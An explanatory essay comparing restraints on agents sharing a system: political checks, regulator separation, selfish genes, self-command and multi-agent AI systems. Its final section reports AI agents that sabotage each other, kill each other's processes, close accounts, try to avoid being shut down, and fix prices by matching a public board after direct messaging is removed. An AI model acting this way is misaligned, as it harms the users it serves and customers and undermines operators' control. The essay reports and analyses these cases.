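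To unite, however, the groups must agree on what counts as abuse. Weingast argued that a written constitution can help by drawing a conspicuous line. His main example is England in the 1680s. The Tories tolerated the Crown's attacks on their Whig rivals, but joined the Whigs against James II when he turned on them too. The settlement that followed listed things a monarch must not do, which made it easier for both parties to recognise the next abuse.

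The theory explains why a constitution with no army to enforce it can restrain a ruler who has one. It is hard to test, because the same conditions can produce either united resistance or fearful obedience, depending on what people expect of each other. It also implies that rulers will try to confuse people about the limits on their power, or share the proceeds of exceeding those limits with one group so that it abandons the other.

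### Splitting a regulator

An enforcer can also be corrupted by those it is supposed to control. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort supposed that a firm can charge too much because it has secrets about its costs, and that a regulator who discovers them might accept a bribe to keep quiet. Dividing the work between two regulators limits what each can offer the firm.

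Suppose a power company has cheap fuel and an efficient plant. If the government learns about only one of these, the company makes an extra 10. If the government learns about neither, the company makes an extra 60. The company would therefore pay a single regulator who knows both facts up to 60 to stay silent, so the government has to offer the regulator a reward of 60 for an honest report.

If one regulator knows about the fuel and another about the plant, each can sell the company silence about only one of them. That silence is worth just 10 to the company as long as the other regulator is honest, so the government can keep both honest with two rewards of a little more than 10. This cuts its bill from 60 to slightly over 20.

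This saving depends on the regulators not making a deal together. If they did, the company could pay them 25 each and still be 10 better off. Separation also has a drawback, because each regulator has only part of the information. In this model, the government would have no reason to separate the regulators if they were certain to be honest.

### Capture, deadlock and collusion

Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government can save money on policing by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. In the prisoner's dilemma, catching one defector in ten and imposing a fine of 21 deters as well as catching half of them and imposing a fine of 4.2. But larger fines require inspectors to be more honest, because a defector facing a fine of 21 would pay an inspector up to that amount to ignore the offence, and an innocent person might pay as much to avoid a false accusation.

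A regulator can come to serve the industry it regulates, which is called capture, even if nobody bribes it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. From 1935 until 1980, new American trucking companies generally had to convince a federal commission that the public needed them, and existing companies could object. Such a rule may reduce conflict between established firms, but it harms customers and newcomers.

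Adding more checks makes capture harder but can cause deadlock. Suppose each branch of a government approves a useful measure with probability 0.9 and an abusive one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If all of them have to agree:

| Branches | Useful measures that pass | Abusive measures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Adding a second branch blocks most of the abuse with little downside, but the last few branches added mainly block useful measures. A branch that can stop the whole government may also use the threat of deadlock to demand concessions. In late 2025, American politicians could not agree on a spending bill, and much of the federal government closed for 43 days.

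The table also assumes that the branches decide independently. If all five answer to the same leader, they approve 30 per cent of abusive measures, the same share as a single branch would. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that this often happens in the United States when one party controls both the presidency and Congress, because politicians are more loyal to their party than to their branch.

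### Institutions for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several institutions on the same agents. They gave six language models four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a game about sharing the returns on an investment, a game about contributing to a common pot, and a game in which two players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. They told each model to maximise its own points. With no institution in place, recent models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

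The researchers then tried four ways to support cooperation:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and could see what had happened in the last three.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round but could see how their new partner had behaved. In one version they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Delegation.** Players could hand over their decision to a third party whose plan was public. The paper calls it a mediator, but it acts for the players instead of only advising them.
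- **Contracts.** Players could agree to pay each other depending on what each of them did.

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a good delegate would cooperate if both players had delegated and defect if only one had. Two players who delegate get 3 each, but if only one delegates, the other gets at most 1. A good contract would make anyone who defects pay the other player a fine of 3. Cooperating then yields 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

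The models had to propose these plans and contracts themselves and vote on them. Tewolde and colleagues scored the outcomes so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant universal cooperation. They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models were earning most:

| | Average score | Score after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| **No institution** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
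| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | Not tested |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 0.23 | Not tested |
| **Delegation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition between models made cooperation rarer when there was no institution and almost universal when there was a good one. This is encouraging, because an institution that relied on the models' kindness would fail as users abandoned the kind ones. In their written reasoning, the models also mostly justified cooperation as in their own interest.

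The poor results for reputation are surprising, since all the institutions except the simpler version of reputation can in theory support full cooperation between rational players at every stage of the game. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Reputation may have done poorly partly because the models could not choose their partners. In simulations where individuals could choose, records of past behaviour were much more useful.

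In theory, all the agents could also keep defecting under any of these institutions, so the institutions' success depends on what the agents expect of each other. Each combination of models, game and institution ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and stronger ones may find better contracts or better ways around them. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents that cooperate well may collude against everyone else.

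The experiment tested whether agents would design and accept good institutions, but not whether those institutions could resist attack. Its software carried out every plan and payment as agreed. No agent could refuse to pay, bribe the delegate, retaliate after the game or rewrite the program that enforced the contract.

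## Parts that cannot leave: genes in an organism and interests in a person

The contracts between language models held because no player could alter the software that carried them out. Genes have no enforcer outside the body and are restrained mostly by other genes in the same cells. A gene that does badly in one body can rarely move to another. Someone trying to give up smoking has a similar problem, because the wish to smoke and the wish to stop are in the same body and neither can leave it.

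Genes are agents only in a loose sense, since they have no aims. But natural selection preserves the versions that leave the most copies, so genes often behave as if they were competing.

### How a gene can gain while the body loses

Most animals carry two versions of each gene, one from each parent, and each version normally has a 50 per cent chance of being passed on in a given sperm or egg. A gene can leave more copies by helping the body to have more offspring, which benefits nearly all the other genes too. It can also do so by getting into more than half of the offspring, at the expense of the version it is paired with. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, use that term for stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when this harms the organism.

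Suppose a new version of a gene reaches 90 per cent of its carrier's offspring instead of 50 per cent, in both sexes, but cuts the carrier's fertility by 30 per cent. For each offspring an ordinary animal would have, the carrier has 0.7, and 90 per cent of those inherit the new version. The carrier therefore passes on 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 copies, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary version. While it is rare, the new version becomes 26 per cent more common every generation. It would go from one in a thousand copies of the gene to half of them in fewer than 30 generations, and it could still spread if it cut fertility by as much as 44 per cent.

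The advantage lasts only while there are ordinary versions to displace. The new version stops gaining from unfair transmission once every animal has two copies of it, but all the animals then have 30 per cent fewer offspring than their ancestors did. As in the prisoner's dilemma, behaviour that benefits one individual leaves everyone worse off when all adopt it.

Genes on other chromosomes leave fewer copies from the start. Each still has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each offspring, so in a carrier it leaves 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 copies instead of 0.5. Any of these genes that could silence the cheat without much harm to the carrier would leave more copies.

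### What holds genes back

Most genes can leave the body only in its sperm or eggs, alongside other genes, so a gene normally does well only if the body does. Versions of a gene can still compete for a place in each sperm or egg, but meiosis, the cell division that produces these cells, chooses between them by something like a fair lottery. The losing version can usually do nothing to change the result, whereas rivals who draw lots for a throne need something to hold the loser to it.

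Meiosis also shuffles stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes. This makes cheating harder, because a cheat often needs one gene that makes a poison and another that protects sperm from it. If the shuffling separates the two, the poison can disable sperm that carry the gene for it. David Haig and Alan Grafen suggested in 1991 that this protection against cheating may help explain why the shuffling evolved.

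Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have their own small sets of genes. If both parents passed them on, two strains would share each cell, and a strain that copied itself faster could take over even if it supplied less energy. Yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, and some defective strains spread this way. In most animals only the mother passes them on, so competing strains seldom share a cell.

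But this separation creates another conflict, because mitochondria that pass only through females gain nothing from males. Many plants inherit mitochondria only through seeds, and in more than 140 species biologists have found plants whose mitochondria prevent them from making working pollen. Suppose a plant that stops making pollen can produce 20 per cent more seeds. Its mitochondria then leave 20 per cent more copies, but its nuclear genes, which usually leave half their copies through pollen, leave 40 per cent fewer. In many of these species, nuclear genes that restore the pollen have evolved.

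Development from a single cell prevents most conflict between the cells of a body. Nearly all of a person's cells descend from one fertilised egg and start with the same genes, so a skin cell that never reproduces still helps pass on copies of its genes. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* instead forms a body from separate cells that gather when food runs out. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk that holds up the rest as spores. If different strains gather together, some contribute less than their share of the stalk and form more than their share of the spores.

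When a gene does cheat, the rest of the genome may suppress it. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that nearly all the other genes share a benefit from suppressing it, and called them a parliament of genes. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models genes that get into more offspring by distorting a trait, such as the proportion of daughters, away from what is best for the organism. A suppressor of such a gene spreads if it harms the organism less than the distortion does.

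In one example, a gene that reaches 60 per cent of its carrier's offspring reduces the carrier's fertility by 10 per cent, and one that reaches all of them halves it. Natural selection favours stronger and stronger versions, because each can displace the one before. But suppressing the gene reduces fertility by only 10 per cent, so a suppressor starts to spread once the gene reaches more than 60 per cent of offspring. The gene then loses its advantage and disappears. Distorting genes therefore either stay weak or become strong enough to be suppressed.

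The minority's size also matters. If a fraction *θ* of genes would benefit from a distortion, and distorters and suppressors arise equally readily, each distorter strong enough to provoke suppression goes unsuppressed for about *θ*/(1 − *θ*) of the time on average. Scott and West estimate that about 4 per cent of a woman's genes would gain from a surplus of daughters, so such a distorter would go unsuppressed for about 4 per cent of the time. A higher mutation rate would not raise this figure, because suppressors would also arise faster. But if suppressors arose only a tenth as readily as distorters, it would be about 40 per cent.

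This result is theoretical, but biologists know of suppressors that work in the way it requires. In one fruit fly, a gene called *Dox* skews the sex ratio, and another gene, *nmy*, destroys the molecules that carry *Dox*'s instructions. Such a suppressor also avoids the problem that makes people reluctant to punish each other, because it restores the fertility of the organism that carries it and so spreads without the rest of the genome having to share the burden.

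Some of these restraints resemble those between separate agents, and others do not:

| Restraint on genes | Closest counterpart among separate agents |
|---|---|
| **Fair meiosis** | An institution that allocates a prize by lot |
| **Mitochondria from one parent** | Separation, because rival strains seldom share a cell |
| **Suppression by other genes** | An institution that blocks harmful actions |
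| **Development from a single cell** | None, because it makes the parts near-copies of each other |
| **Shared reproductive fate** | No full counterpart, since even business partners can usually earn a living elsewhere |

Development from one cell removes the difference in interests between the parts instead of limiting what they do about it, so it is arguably not a restraint. Borders and courts, by contrast, cannot make two rival firms identical.

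### Mice and cancer

The *t* haplotype, a group of linked genes in house mice, has survived for perhaps 1.5 to 2 million years by biasing inheritance in its favour after meiosis. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population*, a male carrier makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the *t* haplotype, but it damages the tails of the sperm that lack it, so up to 99 per cent of his offspring can inherit it. Female carriers pass it on to about half of theirs. Four reversed stretches of the chromosome prevent the usual shuffling of genes from breaking up the group.

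Mice that inherit two copies of the same variant of the *t* haplotype generally die in the womb. When two carriers mate, nearly half of their embryos can die this way. *A genetic tool to manipulate litter size* proposes using this effect to produce smaller litters in laboratories. If male carriers passed the haplotype to 90 per cent of their offspring and it did no other harm, it would spread until two thirds of adult mice carried it and one embryo in five died.

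*Genomic resources for wild populations of the house mouse, Mus musculus* describes carriers of the *t* haplotype as rare in the wild. One possible reason is that females often mate with several males. Suppose a female mates with one carrier and one ordinary male, who produce equal amounts of sperm. Half of the carrier's sperm don't work, so he fathers a third of the litter instead of half. Nearly all of that third inherits *t*, whereas each of an ordinary male's gene versions would reach a quarter of the litter. The advantage of *t* is therefore about 33 per cent, compared with about 100 per cent when the female mates only with the carrier, and it would approach zero as the number of rival males grew.

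The mouse case shows that the parliament of genes can't prevent every kind of cheating. This is consistent with Scott and West, whose model leaves out genes that spread by killing rival sperm without distorting a trait. *Ancient gene drives* notes that such genes usually take over a population or are suppressed, but that some persist at stable levels, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years. It is still unclear how often human genes cheat in this way. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes knowledge of unequal transmission in people and livestock as in its infancy.

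Cancer is a more familiar failure. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated 20 million new cases and 9.7 million deaths in 2022, and that about one person in five develops the disease. The body's cells start with the same genes, but mutations make some of them divide when they should not. A cancer cell's descendants nearly always die with the patient, but they multiply until then because selection among cells favours whichever divide fastest now.

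Bodies use both policing and separation against cancer. The gene *TP53* can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it destroy itself. Elephants have about 20 copies of this gene, and Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that cancer kills about 5 per cent of them, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. The gut lining has millions of tiny pits, each with its own dividing cells, so a fast-growing mutant usually takes over only one pit. These defences fail more often in old age, when natural selection is weak because most people have already had their children.

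### Rival interests in one person

The interests within a person also depend on a single body, but they can take turns controlling it. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled admiring a polar explorer who had toughened himself against the cold as a boy. Schelling decided to sleep with one blanket too few. Each night he woke too cold to fetch the blanket and resolved to put it back the next day, but at bedtime he was warm again and left it off.

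People often behave as if they had two selves competing for control, and Schelling thought they could manage their own later behaviour much as they would manage someone else's. An adult who scratches while asleep can wear mittens to bed, just as a parent puts mittens on a child who does the same. He did not mean this as a theory of what a self is.

In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), Schelling pointed out that the self who wants to quit smoking may be in charge most of the time, but the self who wants to smoke needs only an occasional turn to ruin the plan. For example, a smoker who resists for 23 hours a day can still smoke a packet in the remaining hour.

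The psychiatrist George Ainslie traced this contest to the way people value delayed rewards. In experiments, both people and animals tend to discount rewards hyperbolically, which means that value falls steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. A simple version divides a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose someone can have a reward of 3 on Monday or a reward of 10 on Thursday:

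| | Value of 3 on Monday | Value of 10 on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen from Sunday** | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Seen from Monday** | 3 | 2.5 |

On Sunday the person plans to wait, and on Monday changes their mind without having learned anything new. If value fell by the same percentage every day, the preference would never reverse.

*A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) sets out Ainslie's view that this produces limited warfare between a person's successive states of mind. In each state, the person wants to resist temptation in all the others but prefers to give in now, much as each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma wants everyone else to cooperate. People can escape this conflict by treating each choice as a precedent. If giving in today means giving in every time, today's choice is between always resisting and always giving in.

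The philosopher Jon Elster uses an example in *Explaining Social Behavior* to show why this works. Suppose the same choice comes up again six days after the first. On the first Monday, the two small rewards are together worth 3 + 3/7 = 3.43, and the two large ones are worth 2.5 + 10/10 = 3.5. Someone who compares the two series will wait, but would give in if they considered each choice alone.

### Are these separate agents?

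Elster uses the language of future selves but calls it a metaphor, and some of his examples show where the comparison with separate agents fails. When he cycled home up a steep hill, he was often tempted to get off and walk. He kept going by telling himself that if he walked today, he would walk every day. He considers this magical thinking. Riding today may strengthen his legs a little, but otherwise walking today would not make him any less free to ride tomorrow.

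This objection is right about precedents that change nothing, but some lapses do have effects. A dieter who is unsure of their willpower may take a midnight feast as evidence that they have little, and stop trying. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) explains private rules in this way. On this account, a lapse matters because the person will remember it, and the rule weakens if they conveniently forget their lapses or find excuses for them.

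A stronger reason to doubt Ainslie's comparison is that players in repeated games can retaliate against someone who defected earlier, but a person's later self cannot retaliate against an earlier one. Someone who drinks on Friday may have an unpleasant Saturday, with no way to punish the Friday self for it. A known end would also undermine cooperation. Elster (1985), in *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem*, notes that players have no reason to cooperate in a game they know to be the last, which removes the reason in the game before it, and so on back to the start. Ainslie's comparison is still useful for explaining why precedents matter.

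### What a divided person can still do

Binding oneself in advance is the restraint that carries over best to a single person, because the present self can influence what the later self does. Elster lists five ways to do it: remove the tempting option, add a penalty for choosing it, add a reward for waiting, impose a delay, or avoid whatever triggers the craving. A Christmas savings account that forbids early withdrawals removes the tempting option, and Schelling observed that people accepted lower interest in return for this protection from themselves.

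A clinic for cocaine addiction in Denver combined a penalty with a delay. According to Elster, doctors in treatment could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use and asking to lose their licences. The clinic sent the letter if they tested positive. Doctors could withdraw from the arrangement by giving two weeks' notice, which they could cancel during that time. Many gave notice, but all of them cancelled it. The delay allowed time for their interest in recovery to regain control.

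In a more rigorous 2006 study of binding, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered a random group of customers at a bank in the Philippines an account that stayed locked until a date or a balance the customer had chosen. Only 28 per cent opened one, but after a year savings in the whole group that received the offer had grown by about 80 percentage points more than in the comparison group. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2010 on smokers who were offered the chance to deposit money and lose it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but the whole group that received the offer was about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group.

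Private rules need no lock or deposit, but their limits must be hard to stretch. The philosopher Immanuel Kant allowed himself one pipe after breakfast, but he bought bigger pipes as the years passed. Elster thinks that "never" is often the only rule people can keep, which makes overeating harder to control than smoking because people can't give up eating. Rules can also become too strict. In one of his examples, someone walks five miles through a blizzard to buy a toothbrush, fearing that one missed night of brushing will lead to many more.

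Outside enforcers help only if the person can't dismiss them. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge hired a man to keep him out of shops that sold opium, but as the man's employer he could cancel the order. Courts are more independent, but according to a review in Partisan Review (1984) of Schelling's work, the law generally doesn't provide this kind of help. For example, a person can't make a binding agreement to be locked up on a diet farm. Some American states do let gamblers ban themselves from casinos.

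The law has good reason to hesitate before enforcing a person's earlier decision against a later one, because the earlier decision may be the wrong one. Schelling's dieters include people who starve themselves out of vanity and occasionally decide to enjoy a good meal with friends. Always enforcing the earlier decision would prevent them from having that meal.

Other restraints hardly work inside a person. An interest can't move to another body. Staying away from a casino separates the person from the temptation, but it doesn't separate the person's conflicting interests from each other. Those interests can't negotiate, even through a mediator, because they are never in control at the same time. Someone can leave a note on Monday to read on Friday, but any reply would come too late to change what they did on Monday.

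### Can a shared fate replace exit?

Parts that can't leave a whole might not need to, if a part that harmed the whole always harmed itself too. This argument has three premises: a part can gain only when the whole does, the harm it causes reaches it soon enough to affect its behavior, and it can't escape to another whole.

The first premise fails even when all the parts share every loss equally. Suppose ten parts share 100, so each gets 10, and one part can take an extra 3 for itself by destroying 8 of the total. Its share of the damage is only 0.8, so it ends up with 12.2 while the others get 9.2. If all ten do the same, 20 is left to share and each gets 2 + 3 = 5. If there were only two parts, the thief would lose 4 to gain 3. In general, a shared fate deters a part only if its gain is smaller than the damage divided by the number of parts. Exit places the loss more precisely on the part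 that caused it, because victims who leave can stop sharing that loss.

William Hamilton described an extreme case in 1967. A Y chromosome passes only from fathers to sons, so one that caused its carrier to have only sons would leave twice as many copies as an ordinary one. If one male in a thousand carried it at first, about half of males would carry it after 10 generations. After 15, around 98 of every 100 newborns would be male, and the species would soon die out along with the chromosome. Natural selection would favour the chromosome in every generation until the species died out.

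The second premise fails when the gain comes before the loss. A cancer cell multiplies years before the patient dies, and a drinker enjoys the evening before the hangover. Discounting makes this worse for the drinker, who cares about the next morning but gives it too little weight when deciding whether to drink.

Some genes also escape the shared fate. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome and occasionally get into another species. One, the P-element, invaded a common species of fruit fly in the twentieth century. According to *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans are uncorrelated with levels of P-element piRNAs*, it can make the offspring of some crosses sterile, and invading new species may be essential to the long-term survival of these elements. Cancers occasionally escape too. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial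 tumour by biting each other, and its cells have outlived the animal they came from by decades. In both cases, the ability to leave helps the part that does the damage, whereas among people it often protects the victim.

A shared fate therefore does not restrain a part that can gain at the others' expense, but it gives the others a reason to stop that part. In the example with ten parts, the nine victims lose a total of 7.2, so preventing the theft is worth up to 7.2 to them. Suppressor genes can stop a cheating gene because they are present in the same cells at the same time. Saturday's self has just as much to lose from Friday's drinking but arrives too late to stop it, so whichever self is in charge on Thursday has to prevent it.

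## AI agents in one computer system

An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task by running commands, editing files and reading the results, often for hours without help. Agents that share machines and budgets are in a similar position to genes in one body, because each depends on a system that the others can alter. But people decide what each agent should do and what it may change, so they can redesign the restraints much faster than natural selection can.

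Agents can share a system without conflict. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on the same code with no active human direction. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) that could build the Linux operating system. Those agents all had the same goal. Conflict is more likely when agents serve different people or need the same scarce resource, and tests of one agent at a time may not reveal it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members.

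### Three agents and one program

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported tests in which it gave agents conflicting orders. Each run involved three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that works like a separate one. A fourth held the backend of an application (the part its users never see), written in Python. Each agent had to rewrite this backend in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Runs lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model it tested.

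The backend could end up in only one language, so the agents kept undoing each other's work. Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, when they were only following different orders. Each began to sabotage the others while protecting its own version. The sabotage became increasingly aggressive, and agents stopped each other's programs and closed each other's accounts on the shared machine. One agent noted in its reasoning that an endless fight would make the application unusable, which would have been worse for all three users than almost any agreement.

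Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the fight was still going on when time ran out. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs (about 118 of the 120) ended in a truce.

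The 98 per cent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. The figure is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 can stop a fight, but weaker evidence that it avoids starting one. Anthropic also warns that more capable models are not always better at making peace and can take forceful action more quickly.

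Running the agents on separate machines did not prevent the fights, because they all still needed the same backend and had no reason to attack one another's machines. Each agent had full administrative rights over the machine that held the backend, so any of them could change any file, stop any program or close any account there.

Full rights also favoured whoever struck first, as in Fearon's example of the gunslingers. Once an agent had closed the other accounts, their owners could no longer close its own. More limited rights could have removed that advantage. If each agent had been able to change only its own copy of the backend, all three could have finished their work, and a person could then have chosen which version to use. The agents would have produced two versions that nobody needed, but a single decision would have replaced four hours of possible fighting.

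### A clash that nobody staged

A similar fight broke out by accident among agents whose goals did not clash. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes agents solving mathematics problems. A fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to the AI service. Many of the agents killed others that shared these resources and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some wrongly concluded that an automatic safety filter was stopping their work.

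One agent's solution took nothing away from another's, so these agents affected each other only through what they shared. Giving each agent its own directory and its own allowance of requests would probably have prevented most of the trouble. In the backend experiment, such a division could not have satisfied all three orders, because the orders concerned the same program.

The same model that nearly always reached a truce over the backend could therefore also fight over almost nothing. The agents in the accident may have fought because they did not understand who or what was stopping them. In the backend experiment, agents that made peace often did so after recognising that the others had conflicting orders, and they left written apologies or proposals where the others could find them.

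Nobody has a good estimate of how often such clashes happen. Anthropic found this one instance while monitoring most of its own internal use of Mythos 5, and described such fights as very rare. Other organisations may run more agents in one system or monitor them less. The backend experiment drew on behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use, but the agents' orders made a clash certain. It therefore shows what agents may do in a conflict but doesn't measure how likely they are to get into one.

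### Dividing the work

Separation works much better when people can divide the task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In earlier trials, 100 agents shared one machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

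Each of the 1,000 agents therefore had its own virtual machine and its own branch, a private copy of the code that it could change without affecting the others. The agents claimed tasks and posted notes in a shared database. When an agent finished a proof, it submitted it to a common version of the code, where an automatic grader checked it. These agents had much less reason to interfere with each other's unfinished work than the agents fighting over the backend did.

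A smaller team had produced the first version of the proof in September 2026. Anthropic kept each theorem's statement and proof in separate files, partly to save computing time. This resembles Parnas's method of hiding details behind an interface, since an agent using a theorem needs its statement but not its proof.

All 1,000 agents had the same goal, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that the earlier team had proved. The run therefore shows that separation can keep agents in a large team from interfering with each other's work, but not that it would restrain agents with conflicting orders.

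When a task is harder to divide, agents may avoid disputes by hardly working together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed set of edits that someone must accept, or merge. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. The agents abandoned many after they conflicted with other proposals.

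Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, largely because the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and merged most of their pull requests. This fits Colfer and Baldwin's finding that people who coordinate better need less separation. All the models built poor games, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to people, so the experiment can't show how much the lack of shared work harmed the result.

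Separation does little harm when agents don't need each other's results. Anthropic tested two ways of using agents to find security flaws in software. Some agents worked separately, each on an assigned part, while a group of 45 could talk to each other and choose where to look. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group used about four times as much computing and searched more widely. In the parts that both searched, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computing, and only 12 flaws were found by both.

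Copies of one model can also interfere with each other because they make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name. Choosing the option that stands out helps people who need to agree without talking, but it causes problems when agents need to choose different things. Numbering the agents beforehand and having each include its number in the branch name would prevent these duplicate names.

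### Talking teams and silent teams

Many agents that share a system will work for different people who have no quarrel with each other but can't all have what they want. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied such cases in 77 scenarios, of which 74 form a benchmark called MAMUBench. They compared three arrangements:

- **A coordinator.** One agent serves all the users.
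- **A silent team.** Each user has a separate agent, and the agents can't message each other.
- **A peer-to-peer team.** Each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other.

In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to get jobs done overnight. The jobs use AI models, which handle text in small units called tokens, and there are not enough tokens for everyone. In one example, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but their shared budget is 100 million. Every job starts automatically and takes about 15 hours. If no agent does anything, the budget runs out after about five hours, when almost no jobs are complete.

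A good settlement is not hard to find. Nadia, a researcher, needs her results for an important meeting on Monday. Viktor, another researcher, wants his for a paper, though his later jobs add less than his first few. Omar has routine tests and has told his agent to drop as many as necessary. Rosa has said her work can wait until Friday. Running all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's would use 99 million tokens.

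The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total. These are the averages for two Claude models over all the budget scenarios:

| | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5** | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Being able to talk raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 7 to 30 per cent, but one agent acting for everyone still did twice as well. Much of this gap came from inaction rather than fighting. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent, so the average number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. Like people who leave others to punish cheats, no agent took responsibility for a decision that would have helped them all.

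Messages made much less difference in a simulated clinic with no free appointments. A separate agent handled each patient who called with an urgent problem during the morning. To fit an urgent patient in, the agent had to move someone with a routine appointment and then find that person another time. A case counted as a success only if the agent did both.

Silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0 per cent of the runs that both silent and talking teams completed, compared with 69.5 per cent for talking teams. Silent teams also did better with Qwen3.8-max, a Chinese model, by 80.9 to 76.5 per cent. Talking teams did slightly better with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, but some of its silent agents had stopped responding altogether.

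Agents in these silent teams could still read a shared calendar and shared notes on each patient, so they lost only direct messages. The notes may already have held most of what an agent needed to know. The study doesn't establish why direct messages made Opus 5 teams worse, but it shows that more information would not have been enough. Of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed when details arrived over several calls, 57 per cent were handled by an agent that had every relevant fact by the time it last acted.

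In another experiment, agents sent the right message, but the recipient acted before reading it. Groups of 4 to 16 users each asked an agent to help arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams of agents that communicated with each other. Teams that did not communicate rarely honoured it.

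In 94 to 99 per cent of the talking teams' completed orders and bookings, the request had gone to the agent that completed them. But agents didn't see new messages until their next turn, so that agent had seen the request in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. It honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time if it had seen it, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Schelling's point that a threat works only if the other side receives it is also true of a polite request.

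Agents that read each other's messages may still fail to combine what they know. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and choose between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and the case for the better one depended on facts that only individual agents had. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

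### When the system carries the signal

Blocking messages has less effect if agents can coordinate through the system they share. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began to fix prices almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public board.

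Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item, and 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest, at any price up to 16. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 items and earns 180 a round. A seller that charges a penny less can sell all 90 and earn nearly 540. But the others will see the new price and can cut their own to 10 from then on, which leaves no profit for anyone. Undercutting gains about 360 once and loses 180 in every later round, so it is unprofitable if a seller values each round's profit at least two thirds as much as the previous round's. With eight sellers the threshold is seven eighths.

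The sellers can collude without talking because they can see on the board when one of them cuts its price. Hiding rivals' prices would make collusion harder, but if customers used the same board, they would also have more trouble finding the cheapest seller.

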